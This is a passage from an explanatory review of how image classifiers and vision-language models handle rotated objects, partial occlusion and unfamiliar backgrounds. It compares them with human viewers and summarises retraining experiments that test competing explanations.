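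One can use these results to estimate the networks' accuracy on an unbiased set. Ollikka and colleagues cite a failure rate of 14.5% for EfficientNet on random poses, based on Abbas and Deny's experiment. If 14.5% of the poses were of the harder kind and the rest were of the easier kind, the five networks would average about 76%. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because Abbas and Deny rotated objects about only one axis at a time. The gap between networks and people would still be more than 20 points, compared with 32 in the original results.

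Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, avoided the problem by choosing pictures without regard to any network's mistakes. Fifteen people saw 176 objects rotated in depth, each for 200 milliseconds and followed by a mask, and assigned each object to one of 16 categories. The participants were more accurate than the networks at every angle, but both did worse on objects seen from the side and worse still on objects seen from above or below. A comparison of the networks suggested that their training method and the number of training images mattered more than whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.

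### Why the extra time helps

People who see a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds do about as badly as the networks. One explanation is that the brain, like an ordinary classifier, first processes a picture in a single pass from simple features to categories. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that this pass takes about 80 milliseconds, after which later visual areas begin to send signals back to earlier ones. A mask after 40 milliseconds would interrupt this feedback. The five vision networks lack such feedback because they perform the same fixed sequence of calculations for every picture.

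Another possible explanation is that the brain needs time to collect enough noisy evidence, which would also make difficult pictures slower to recognise. People may also move their eyes from one part of the object to another, but that takes more than 150 milliseconds, so it can't explain the large improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

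Besides having more time, people in the unlimited-time condition were seeing the pictures for the second time, with both answers on the screen from the start and no mask afterwards. Ollikka and colleagues expect that the earlier glimpse made little difference. The improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds doesn't depend on an earlier glimpse, since different people were tested at each duration, all seeing the pictures for the first time under otherwise identical conditions.

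### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

If hurried people used the same strategy as the networks, they should make mistakes on the same pictures. Two viewers who are both often right will agree on many pictures by chance, so Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

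Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both viewers were right or both were wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5.

The five networks were fairly consistent with one another but much less consistent with the people who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds. Al-Tahan and colleagues found the same with their own pictures. Networks and people who see a picture only briefly may therefore recognise objects in different ways, even when their accuracy is similar.

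Some examples suggest that the networks relied on local features and people on overall shape. All five networks took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, while three out of four people got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the stretcher's thin legs resembled matchsticks, but that its overall structure kept people from making the same mistake. All five networks correctly identified a jellyfish that could also have been a lampshade, while only one person in four did, perhaps because the pattern on its surface was too fine to see in 40 milliseconds. But the researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and they describe their explanation of the stretcher as speculation. Testing it would require changing the stretcher's legs and seeing whether the networks' answers changed.

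### Naming an object and judging how far it has turned

The vision-language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to have compared the leading models of late 2026 with people at naming familiar objects in unusual poses. Some of these models would probably do well, given Gemini's early success, but that is a guess, and a less certain one if they had to come up with the name themselves instead of choosing between two.

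Recent studies have mostly asked a different question, which is whether models can tell how an object is oriented. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, introduced a test called OR-Bench. It shows pairs of photographs of the same product on a turntable, taken at known angles, and asks how far the product has turned. If the two angles are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the answer is the shorter way round:

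$$\theta = \min(|a_1 - a_2|,\ 360^\circ - |a_1 - a_2|)$$

The benchmark has 2,109 questions about 73 objects. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the 12 models tested, and the average of all 12.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Average of 12 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 87.8% | 100% |
| By less than 90°, exactly 90° or more? | 40.3% | 37.9% | 93.3% |
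| By a small, medium or large angle? | 53.1% | 40.5% | 88.9% |
| By which of nine angles? | 34.6% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows it after a given turn? | 37.5% | 29.8% | 87.2% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time on the second and third questions, so most models could detect a rotation but could barely judge its size. Wang and colleagues found that 91.8% to 99.6% of the exact angles chosen by three of the models were 0°, 90° or 180°, although the correct answers were spread over nine angles. The models favoured these angles even when the researchers removed the pictures. People's mistakes were usually near misses, such as answering 30° when the angle was 45°.

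OR-Bench keeps the products upright on a turntable and never requires the model to name them, so it doesn't test recognition in unusual poses. A model could score badly on it and still recognise an overturned chair, or could detect that an upright chair has turned but fail to recognise the chair in any other position.

Other tests of orientation have similar results. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models 33,656 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a car faces the camera and at what angle. The best scores were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the precise ones. On a set of robotics questions in *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 identified the change in camera viewpoint 44% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) makes a related distinction between recognising a picture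 that is already upside down and predicting what a picture would show after it was turned over.

### Where the angle goes

Vision-language models may have more information about rotation than they use. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) fitted simple formulas to recover a picture's rotation angle from the output of the image-processing part of four such models. The formulas were accurate to within about 3° on average, while the complete models failed to state the angle. However, the researchers fitted and tested each formula on rotations of the same picture, so it could have learned what that particular dog or train looks like at each angle. They also rotated pictures in the plane instead of turning objects in depth.

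In a harder test, Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to objects they had not been fitted to. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), the formulas scored 28 to 30 at telling small, medium and large turns apart, and only 15 to 20 at identifying the exact angle. So some of the information about the angle is missing, and the models don't use all of the rest. When the researchers added a small program that read the approximate angle from an early layer and gave it to the model as text, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the three-way question rose from 40.7% to 66.7%.

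In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) showed vision transformers pairs of pictures and tested whether a small classifier could use each layer's activations to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image. For most models, the classifier did best with the middle layers and worse towards the end. A transformer trained on category labels retained less of the necessary information than CLIP, which learned from captions, or the DINO models, which learned from pictures alone.

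A classifier could discard all information about an object's angle and still name the object correctly in every pose, because the label "school bus" is the same whichever way the bus is lying. Such a classifier would do no better than chance on OR-Bench, so poor scores for judging rotation are weak evidence that a model would misname an overturned bus.

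## Tests with hidden parts and unfamiliar surroundings

Turning a bus over changes how nearly every part of it looks to the camera. Parking it half behind a wall leaves the visible half unchanged, and photographing it on a beach doesn't change the bus at all. If a classifier also fails in these last two cases, detectors that work only at familiar angles can't explain those failures.

### What hiding a part should do

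The invented classifier adds 4 units of evidence for each wheel of a bicycle, 2 for the frame and 1 for the saddle, and compares the total with a rival label, "tripod", that always gets 5. Each part contributes separately, so the evidence falls step by step as parts are hidden. Hiding the saddle lowers the total for "bicycle" from 11 to 10. Hiding a wheel as well lowers it to 6, which is still enough for the correct label. The classifier chooses "tripod" only when the second wheel is hidden too.

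Now suppose that all 11 units come from the handlebars. Covering the handlebars would then make the classifier fail, even with both wheels visible, while covering the rest of the bicycle would not change the label.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to which of these a network resembles. A cover that hides a random 30% of each picture will hide a small telling part about 30% of the time, so even the handlebar classifier's average accuracy would decline smoothly as the cover grew. The position of the cover matters more. Brendel and Bethge made ResNet-50 much less confident by covering a small share of each picture in the right places, which suggests that the evidence it uses is fairly concentrated.

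A cover also adds its own edges and surface to the picture. The same detectors process these along with everything else, and the added edges and surface may provide evidence for the wrong category.

### Black squares

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and turned some of the squares black. With a random half of the squares black, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, classified 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, got 0.1%, no better than guessing. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, was right 37% of the time with 90% of the squares black.

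The transformers' internal descriptions of a photograph also changed less when half of it was blacked out. The correlation between the descriptions of the original and half-black versions was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. In the deeper layers of DeiT-B, attention concentrated on the squares that were still visible.

However, this test suits transformers. The black squares match the 16 × 16 patches that DeiT cuts an image into, so every patch is either intact or completely black, and self-attention can give the black ones little weight. ResNet-50's filters slide across the borders between squares. With half the squares black, only about one in 16 blocks of four neighbouring squares stays intact, so most features wider than a single square are damaged. We would expect ResNet-50's collapse from a network that needs small intact shapes, but the test doesn't show what happens when one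 large object stands in front of another.

### Real objects in the way

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, used video frames to test how well networks recognize partly hidden objects. The frames show objects from 23 categories, such as parrot, fish and zebra, with nothing hidden, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the unobstructed pictures only. Twenty people labelled 200 pictures each, and the researchers excluded the two who did unusually badly.

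| Viewer | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer), trained on blended pictures | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |

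The best network was within three points of people at every level. Its accuracy fell by 16.8 points from the first column to the last, compared with 14.7 for people and 17.4 for ResNet-50. Kassaw and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on unobstructed objects largely predicted its accuracy on hidden ones, so no network had a special talent for occlusion. (One that its designers had built to resist occlusion did worst on hidden objects.)

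This gradual decline isn't evidence that a network ignores how parts are arranged, because people's accuracy declined almost as gradually. Adding up local evidence would produce such a decline, but a viewer that checks the arrangement can also recognize objects from fewer parts, as Biederman showed with incomplete drawings.

### Boxes, stripes and fences

Researchers can learn more about the networks from artificial covers, because they can choose what the cover looks like. The next table shows Kassaw and colleagues' results on their full test set with more than half of the object hidden.

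| Network | Nothing hidden | Real occlusion | Black box | Zebra-print box | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 81.1% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |

DeiT was right more than twice as often with a black box as with a zebra-print box, although both hid the same things. The stripes may have counted as evidence for "zebra", one of the 23 categories, as they would in a bag-of-features model. This is a guess, because Kassaw and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the networks gave. It also doesn't fit Swin, which the stripes hardly affected.

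The results for ViT complicate Naseer and colleagues' claim that transformers in general are robust to occlusion. DeiT has the same basic design as ViT and differs mainly in its training, but black boxes reduced ViT's performance far more. Being able to attend to the visible patches evidently isn't enough to make a model robust to occlusion. The further training on 23 categories may also have affected the two models differently.

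The difference between people and the best network, Swin, was clearest when the covers resembled a fence. When much of the picture was hidden, Swin was nearly as accurate as people with solid grey boxes, but people did clearly better with grids and slanted lines that covered the same share. Kassaw and colleagues estimated the effect at about 9 points when the covers hid 70–90% of the picture. In a second experiment, they scattered small square covers evenly over the object. Squares up to 4 pixels wide reduced Swin's accuracy relative to people's more than squares 8 or 16 pixels wide did.

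The local-feature claim explains this occlusion result better than it explains the others. A fence leaves the overall shape of a dog visible but cuts through almost every ear, paw and patch of fur. A network that needs intact small features can't recognise the dog, although a viewer that joins the pieces into one outline still can. Kassaw and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation, that covers smaller than a transformer's image patches contaminate nearly every patch. Both explanations could be true. Each of these experiments had only five human participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

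### Filling in what is hidden

In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked 22 vision-language models questions about occlusion in 1,365 composite images to test whether they could work out what was hidden. The models did significantly worse than people, and neither larger models nor extra reasoning closed the gap. However, understanding occlusion isn't quite the same as naming a half-hidden object, and models have improved a lot since 2025.

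Some networks can use distant parts of a picture to fill in a gap. A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing missing patches of photographs. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave one a broken contour with a missing segment. When they rotated five distant segments but kept the two neighbouring ones fixed, the reconstructed segment changed. They then trained copies of the network further, either on ordinary photographs or on scrambled versions that keep much of the texture but destroy the layout. On incomplete squares and similar figures, the copy trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.52 for matching the expected contours, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the copy trained on scrambled ones scored 0.26.

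This network doesn't classify objects, so the result doesn't show that classifiers do the same. Training a network to fill in gaps rewards it for learning how parts go together, while training on the usual ImageNet labels does little to reward this.

### Grass as an extra part

Class evidence also comes from parts of the picture outside the object. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a grass detector lowers the loss just as a horn detector does, so training gives weight to both. BagNet, for example, uses fingers to recognise a tench.

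Suppose a cow's head gives 3 units of evidence for "cow", its body 3, and the grass around it 3, for a total of 9. On a beach, without the grass, the total drops to 6. If sand and water together give 7 units of evidence for "seal", the classifier will call the cow a seal, even though the cow's parts haven't changed.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example from Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. Clarifai labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

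CLIP's accuracy can depend heavily on a single background feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) lists examples in which disturbing one background feature of a category lowered CLIP's accuracy by between 26 and 75 percentage points. These are chosen examples, and most categories may depend less on a single feature.

### Camera traps

Beery and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar places with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten locations and tested it on pictures taken on other days at those locations and pictures from nine new locations.

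| Pictures | Errors at familiar locations | Errors at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The same species appeared about equally often at both sets of locations, but with whole pictures the network made more than twice as many errors at the new ones. More pictures from the same ten locations would probably not have helped much. With cropped pictures, doubling the training data raised accuracy at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%.

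Cropping out the surroundings cut the gap from 22 points to 11, but errors were still more than twice as common at the new locations. The crops still contained some background around the animal, and the new locations also differed in lighting, distance and camera angle. In one cropped picture, the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. The network had therefore adapted closely to several features of its training locations, including the background.

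Programs that only had to find the animals did much better at new locations. Their average precision fell from about 77% to 71%, and the difference almost disappeared when they could use several pictures in a row. A follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019), therefore proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from the new region.

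### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others. When they pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room, an object detector sometimes missed it completely and once labelled it a chair. Moving the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book and relabel a chair as a couch, in some cases when the elephant wasn't touching them.

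To measure how common this was, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels and compared the detections of the original objects before and after. By a fairly lenient standard, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original objects, the figure fell to 4.5%. Most of the disturbance therefore came from ordinary occlusion, though the pasted object occasionally affected detections of objects it did not cover.

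In one example, YOLOv3 changed its label for a partly visible cat when only the pixels around the cat were changed. It first labelled the cat a zebra, and blanking everything outside the box around the cat made no difference. When the researchers also blanked everything inside the box that wasn't cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog".

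A strictly local strategy can't explain the effects at a distance. In a model like BagNet, the evidence from a patch containing a cup is the same whether or not there is an elephant on the other side of the room. The detectors that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested combine information from larger areas, so the elephant could affect how they detect the cup. The researchers also point to a clean-up step that deletes overlapping boxes, since removing one box can affect what happens to others in turn. The unnaturally sharp edges of cut-out objects may also cause some of the errors.

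### Exchanging backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and placed them on other backgrounds. The table shows the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on only these nine categories. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

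| Test picture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The second row separates the effect of the background from the damage done by cutting and pasting. The damage lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy more than the background did. Accuracy fell by 14 points when the new background came from the right category and by only 6 more when it came from a random one. The network trained on nine categories lost 14 points from the switch to a random category, so it depended on backgrounds much more. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer categories or more data explained the difference, and neither explained much of it.

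For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made the network give the background's category instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, like the results of Alcorn and colleagues' guided search for bad poses. The researchers also report that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly. That figure counts every photograph that the network got right originally and wrong after the object was moved to a random background, so it includes errors caused by cutting and pasting.

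More accurate networks tended to be better at classifying images from the background alone, but were less easily misled by the wrong background. They had evidently learned more about both backgrounds and objects.

### Models that learned from captions

CLIP has mixed results on unfamiliar backgrounds, even though it learned from captions, which can mention the cow and the beach separately. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds against water but only 70.1% against land. When CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), it correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on a beach, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

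Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that older tests make CLIP look more robust than it is because researchers built them around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. Their test, CounterAnimal, uses unaltered photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and less common places, such as polar bears on snow and on bare ground. They found that CLIP models did markedly worse in the less common places, while the backgrounds had little influence on ImageNet networks. The drop was smaller for CLIP models that were larger or trained on better data.

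But a bear on bare ground may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as distance or pose. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by cutting out the animals and showing them to CLIP on plain grey. The difference between the two groups of photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of it therefore had nothing to do with the background. (They used the correct label to choose which cut-out to show, so the absolute scores are flattering, but they did this for both groups.)

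By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading associations than simple classifiers trained on labels. Both results can be right, because models that learn from different pictures pick up different associations, and a test can only include some of them. But *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that losing the usual cues tended to hurt the same categories most across models (an average correlation of 0.69). The models' designs varied widely, so the common cause is probably the photographs people take.

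### A scale of strangeness

Most of these tests compare a usual background with an unusual one. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a scale between the two. They used the list of weights that turns a network's features into evidence for each category. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists for categories $i$ and $j$, the distance between them is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

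The distance is small when the network uses similar features to recognize both categories, as with two kinds of bird. Bersch and colleagues averaged the distance over ten networks. They then removed the original object from each of 1,137 photographs and pasted in objects from categories at increasing distances from the original object's category.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest categories to the farthest. There was no distance at which it dropped suddenly. The pattern depended on how distance was measured, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave different curves. Some backgrounds, mostly rooms and other human surroundings, made recognition easier as the distance grew, and the researchers don't know why.

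They also examined a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by applying its final classification step to each patch separately. In some of the failures, this step assigned many patches to the correct category, but the model's final answer was still wrong. In these cases, the class token, which summarises the picture for the final classification, moved towards the correct category until the last layer, then away from it. The correct category was nearly always among the top five answers. A simple rule that sometimes chose the second-ranked answer over the first corrected 4,277 of these failures and made 456 correct answers wrong, but the researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures.

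In these cases, which were a minority, the network detected the object but failed to use that information. Most of the decline came from pictures in which few patches provided evidence of the object.

### When context is good evidence

People use context too. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. Context also helps models on ordinary photographs. Bersch and colleagues' representative models were 12 to 16 points less accurate when the object appeared on a plain background, although some of that drop may be due to how the objects were cut out.

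Probability theory shows how much weight context deserves. Let $o$ be the object's appearance and $b$ the background. If the two are independent once the category is known, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{seal}\mid o,b)} = \log\frac{P(o\mid\text{cow})}{P(o\mid\text{seal})} + \log\frac{P(b\mid\text{cow})}{P(b\mid\text{seal})} + \log\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{seal})}$$

Even an ideal classifier combines evidence from the background with evidence from the object. If cows and seals are equally common in the photographs, but a beach is 20 times as likely behind a seal as behind a cow, then a brown blur on a beach that could equally be either animal has a 95% probability of being a seal. If the animal is in plain view and its appearance is 1,000 times as likely for a cow as for a seal, the beach reduces the odds in favor of "cow" to 50 to 1, which is still a probability of 98%.

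Relying on context is therefore an error when the background outweighs a clearly visible object, as with the cows on the beach, or when an association from training no longer holds where people use the classifier. For example, each of Beery and colleagues' cameras recorded its own mix of species, so recognising the location helped to predict the animal. At a new location, that knowledge was useless or misleading.

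### Would checking the arrangement help?

Adding up local evidence probably makes the first kind of error worse. A classifier that adds the evidence from ten neighbouring patches of sand treats them as ten separate clues, even though seeing one patch makes the others predictable. If one patch makes "seal" twice as likely as "cow", the classifier counts ten as making it 1,024 times as likely, which overstates the evidence. Training can reduce the weight given to each patch to suit the usual amount of sand, but the background will still tend to outweigh the object when the object is small.

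This is a problem with how the classifier weighs evidence, and checking the arrangement of parts wouldn't necessarily fix it. A model could verify that the cow's head is at the front of its body and still give the sand too much weight. Doshi and colleagues did find that models with high anagram scores tended to rely more on the object in the ImageNet-9 test, which uses Xiao and colleagues' pictures. But models trained on captions were among the best at anagrams, and CLIP, which also learned from captions, is sensitive to backgrounds.

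Checking how parts are arranged would more likely prevent the failure with the fence, which breaks up the small features but leaves the overall shape. A bobcat's parts have the same arrangement at every camera-trap location, so a network that checked the arrangement might be somewhat more consistent across locations, but it would still have to find the parts in unfamiliar light. The elephant can affect recognition of a distant cup only if the model combines information across the picture, which it would also need to do to compare distant parts.

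## Changing the training or the design to find the cause

Finished models differ in data, training and design, so comparing them can't show which difference causes a failure. Researchers can learn more by training their own networks and changing one thing at a time. They have added unusual poses to the training pictures, made the arrangement of parts the only useful clue, given networks hand-drawn outlines of parts, and built in a representation of three-dimensional space.

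### Four explanations

According to the *missing-pose explanation*, networks fail on overturned buses because the training photographs contain hardly any. Alcorn and colleagues checked this for a random sample of poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. For each pose, they found the five most similar pictures among the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the object's category, and none really looked like it. If missing poses are the cause, adding them to the training set should solve the problem without changing the network's design.

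But most people have also seen few overturned buses, and they still recognise them. They must be able to apply what they learned from upright buses, which networks apparently can't do. The other explanations are about what networks lack.

The *shortcut explanation* is that training rewards local features because these are enough to classify most ordinary photographs. It predicts that a network will use the arrangement of parts if its task requires doing so, and will then classify objects in unusual poses more accurately.

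The *3D explanation* is that a network learns how an object looks in flat pictures but not its solid shape, so it can't work out what a bus looks like from below. If this is right, rotation within the picture plane should be easier for the network than rotation in depth, because only rotation in depth brings new surfaces into view. A built-in model of 3D shape should also help the network with poses it has never seen.

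The *processing explanation* is that a single pass through the network isn't enough. People need more than a brief glimpse to recognise rotated objects, which suggests that their brains use the extra time for further processing. If this explanation is right, networks that repeat or revise their calculations should do better than single-pass networks trained on the same pictures.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and fixing one problem can hide another. A network that has seen every bus from every side doesn't need a 3D model to work out how a bus looks from a new angle, so retraining on unusual poses could succeed even if the lack of a 3D model partly causes the failures.

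### Retraining on unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training AlexNet on poses that had led to confident mistakes. They added 30 categories to ImageNet's 1,000, one for each of their 3D object models, and filled each with 1,300 pictures of that object in such poses. They then tested the network on a million new random poses of each object, and on seven objects it had not seen, such as a different bus, from the same categories as seven of the originals.

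| Random poses of | Errors before | Errors after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Seven new objects of the same kinds | 99.81% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 33.3% |

AlexNet could therefore learn to label a particular object in almost any pose, despite its simple design and single pass. But very little of what it learned about one bus applied to other buses.

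This was a harsh test of the missing-pose explanation, because the network saw only one example of each kind of object. From a single bus, it had no way to learn which features all buses share when seen from below. The unusual poses also had their own categories, so training gave the network no reason to connect an overturned bus with the photographs of upright ones. (In the tests, either label counted as correct.)

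Alcorn and colleagues also point out that all the new pictures had a plain grey background, which the network could have used to separate the 30 new categories from the 1,000 old ones. It would then only have had to tell 30 objects apart, possibly by colour or surface detail alone. They suspect that many more objects would improve the results, but suitable computer models of them were too expensive to collect. A fairer test would use hundreds of different buses, give upright and overturned ones the same label, and keep searching for new poses that the retrained network gets wrong.

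Balls provide a kind of natural experiment, because a football looks much the same from every side and ordinary photographs already show nearly all its views. Inception-v3 misclassified three footballs in only 4% to 5% of random poses. It misclassified a volleyball and a table-tennis ball in almost half, but often as something similar, such as a golf ball. The low error rate for footballs is what we would expect if the model fails on poses missing from its training photographs, though a football's black and white pattern may simply be easy to recognise.

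### New combinations of category and viewpoint

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side. One of its several picture sets had 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models seen from five directions, which makes 25 combinations. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six directions.

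Madan and colleagues set aside some combinations of car model and direction for testing, with each model and each direction appearing in exactly one of them. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining combinations but kept the total number of pictures the same, so networks trained on more combinations saw fewer pictures of each. These networks did slightly worse on combinations they had seen but substantially better on ones they hadn't. The researchers checked that the improvement wasn't just because the training angles were closer to the test angles.

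These results favour a modified missing-pose explanation. A network doesn't need training pictures of every object in every pose, provided it has enough pictures of other objects in that pose. The number of pictures never changed, so the improvement came from their variety. However, every test direction had appeared in training with some other car, and all the cars stood on their wheels. The experiment therefore can't show how a network would handle an angle that was missing from its training for all objects, which is closer to the situation of an ImageNet classifier classifying an overturned bus.

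Madan and colleagues tested networks that identified both an object's category and its viewpoint. They compared a network that used the same layers for both tasks with a pair of separate networks, one for each task. On familiar combinations of category and viewpoint, the shared network did as well or slightly better. On new combinations, the separate networks did much better, and doubling the width of the shared network didn't help.

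The researchers think this is because separate networks more easily develop units that respond to one category from every direction. For each unit, they calculated a selectivity $S$ and an invariance $I$:

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S \times I}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred category and $\bar a$ is its average for all other categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest averages for the preferred category across viewpoints. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 for Thunderbirds and 0.2 for other cars, and its response to Thunderbirds varies between 0.7 and 0.9 with the viewpoint. Then $S$ is 0.6, $I$ is 0.8, and the combined score $\Gamma$ is about 0.69. A unit that responds fully to Thunderbirds from the side but not at all from the front has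 an $I$ of 0, so its $\Gamma$ is also 0.

These scores, like accuracy on new combinations, rose with the variety of the training pictures and were higher in the separate networks. This is a correlation, so the specialised units may not be the cause of the better accuracy. But using the same layers for both jobs made recognition worse in this experiment, so making a network keep track of viewpoint doesn't necessarily help it recognise objects from new viewpoints, and if a 3D model helps, it must do more than record the angle.

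### Rotation in the picture and rotation in depth

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, examined which new orientations a network can handle. In a typical experiment, they trained a network to tell 50 aeroplanes apart. They showed it some of the aeroplanes from all directions and the others only in a narrow range of orientations, such as with the nose pointing down. They then tested it on the second group in the remaining orientations. They repeated this with cars and with abstract figures made of cubes.

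When the networks had seen an aeroplane in only some orientations during training, they recognised it best in new views that differed only slightly from a familiar one or looked like a familiar view rotated within the image. They sometimes also succeeded when the outline was the same, as with an aeroplane seen from the front and from behind. They failed in most other orientations.

To measure how far a rotation stays within the picture, Cooper and colleagues used the fact that a single turn about some axis can bring an object from any orientation to any other. If $\mathbf{c}$ is the direction of the camera and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the axis of the turn from a familiar orientation $\theta_s$ to the new one $\theta$, both of length 1, then

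$$E(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s} \left|\mathbf{c}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{e}}_{\theta,\theta_s}\right|$$

$E$ is 1 if the object only has to turn like a clock hand facing the camera, and 0 if every possible turn is entirely in depth. A formula combining $E$, the size of the smallest turn and the similarity of outlines predicted the pattern of successes with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition.

This result favours the 3D explanation. Rotations in the picture and rotations in depth were equally absent from training for the partly seen aeroplanes, so the missing-pose explanation alone doesn't predict a difference between them. The networks had also seen up to 40 other aeroplanes from every direction, which should have been enough to learn how turning an aeroplane changes its appearance. They could tell all 50 apart in the orientations they had trained on, so the new views weren't too ambiguous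 to recognise. Cooper and colleagues suggest that rotation in depth is harder because the object hides some of its own parts.

When the researchers increased the number of fully seen aeroplanes from 10 to 40, again keeping the total number of pictures the same, accuracy in new orientations rose, mainly for rotations within the picture. This may explain why Abbas and Deny found that classifiers trained on ordinary photographs fail even when an object is only rotated within the picture. Ordinary photographs show few objects in all orientations, so a classifier has few examples from which to learn to recognise other objects when they are rotated. This part of the problem is easy to fix. When Cooper and colleagues randomly rotated all the training pictures, accuracy became high for rotations within the picture.

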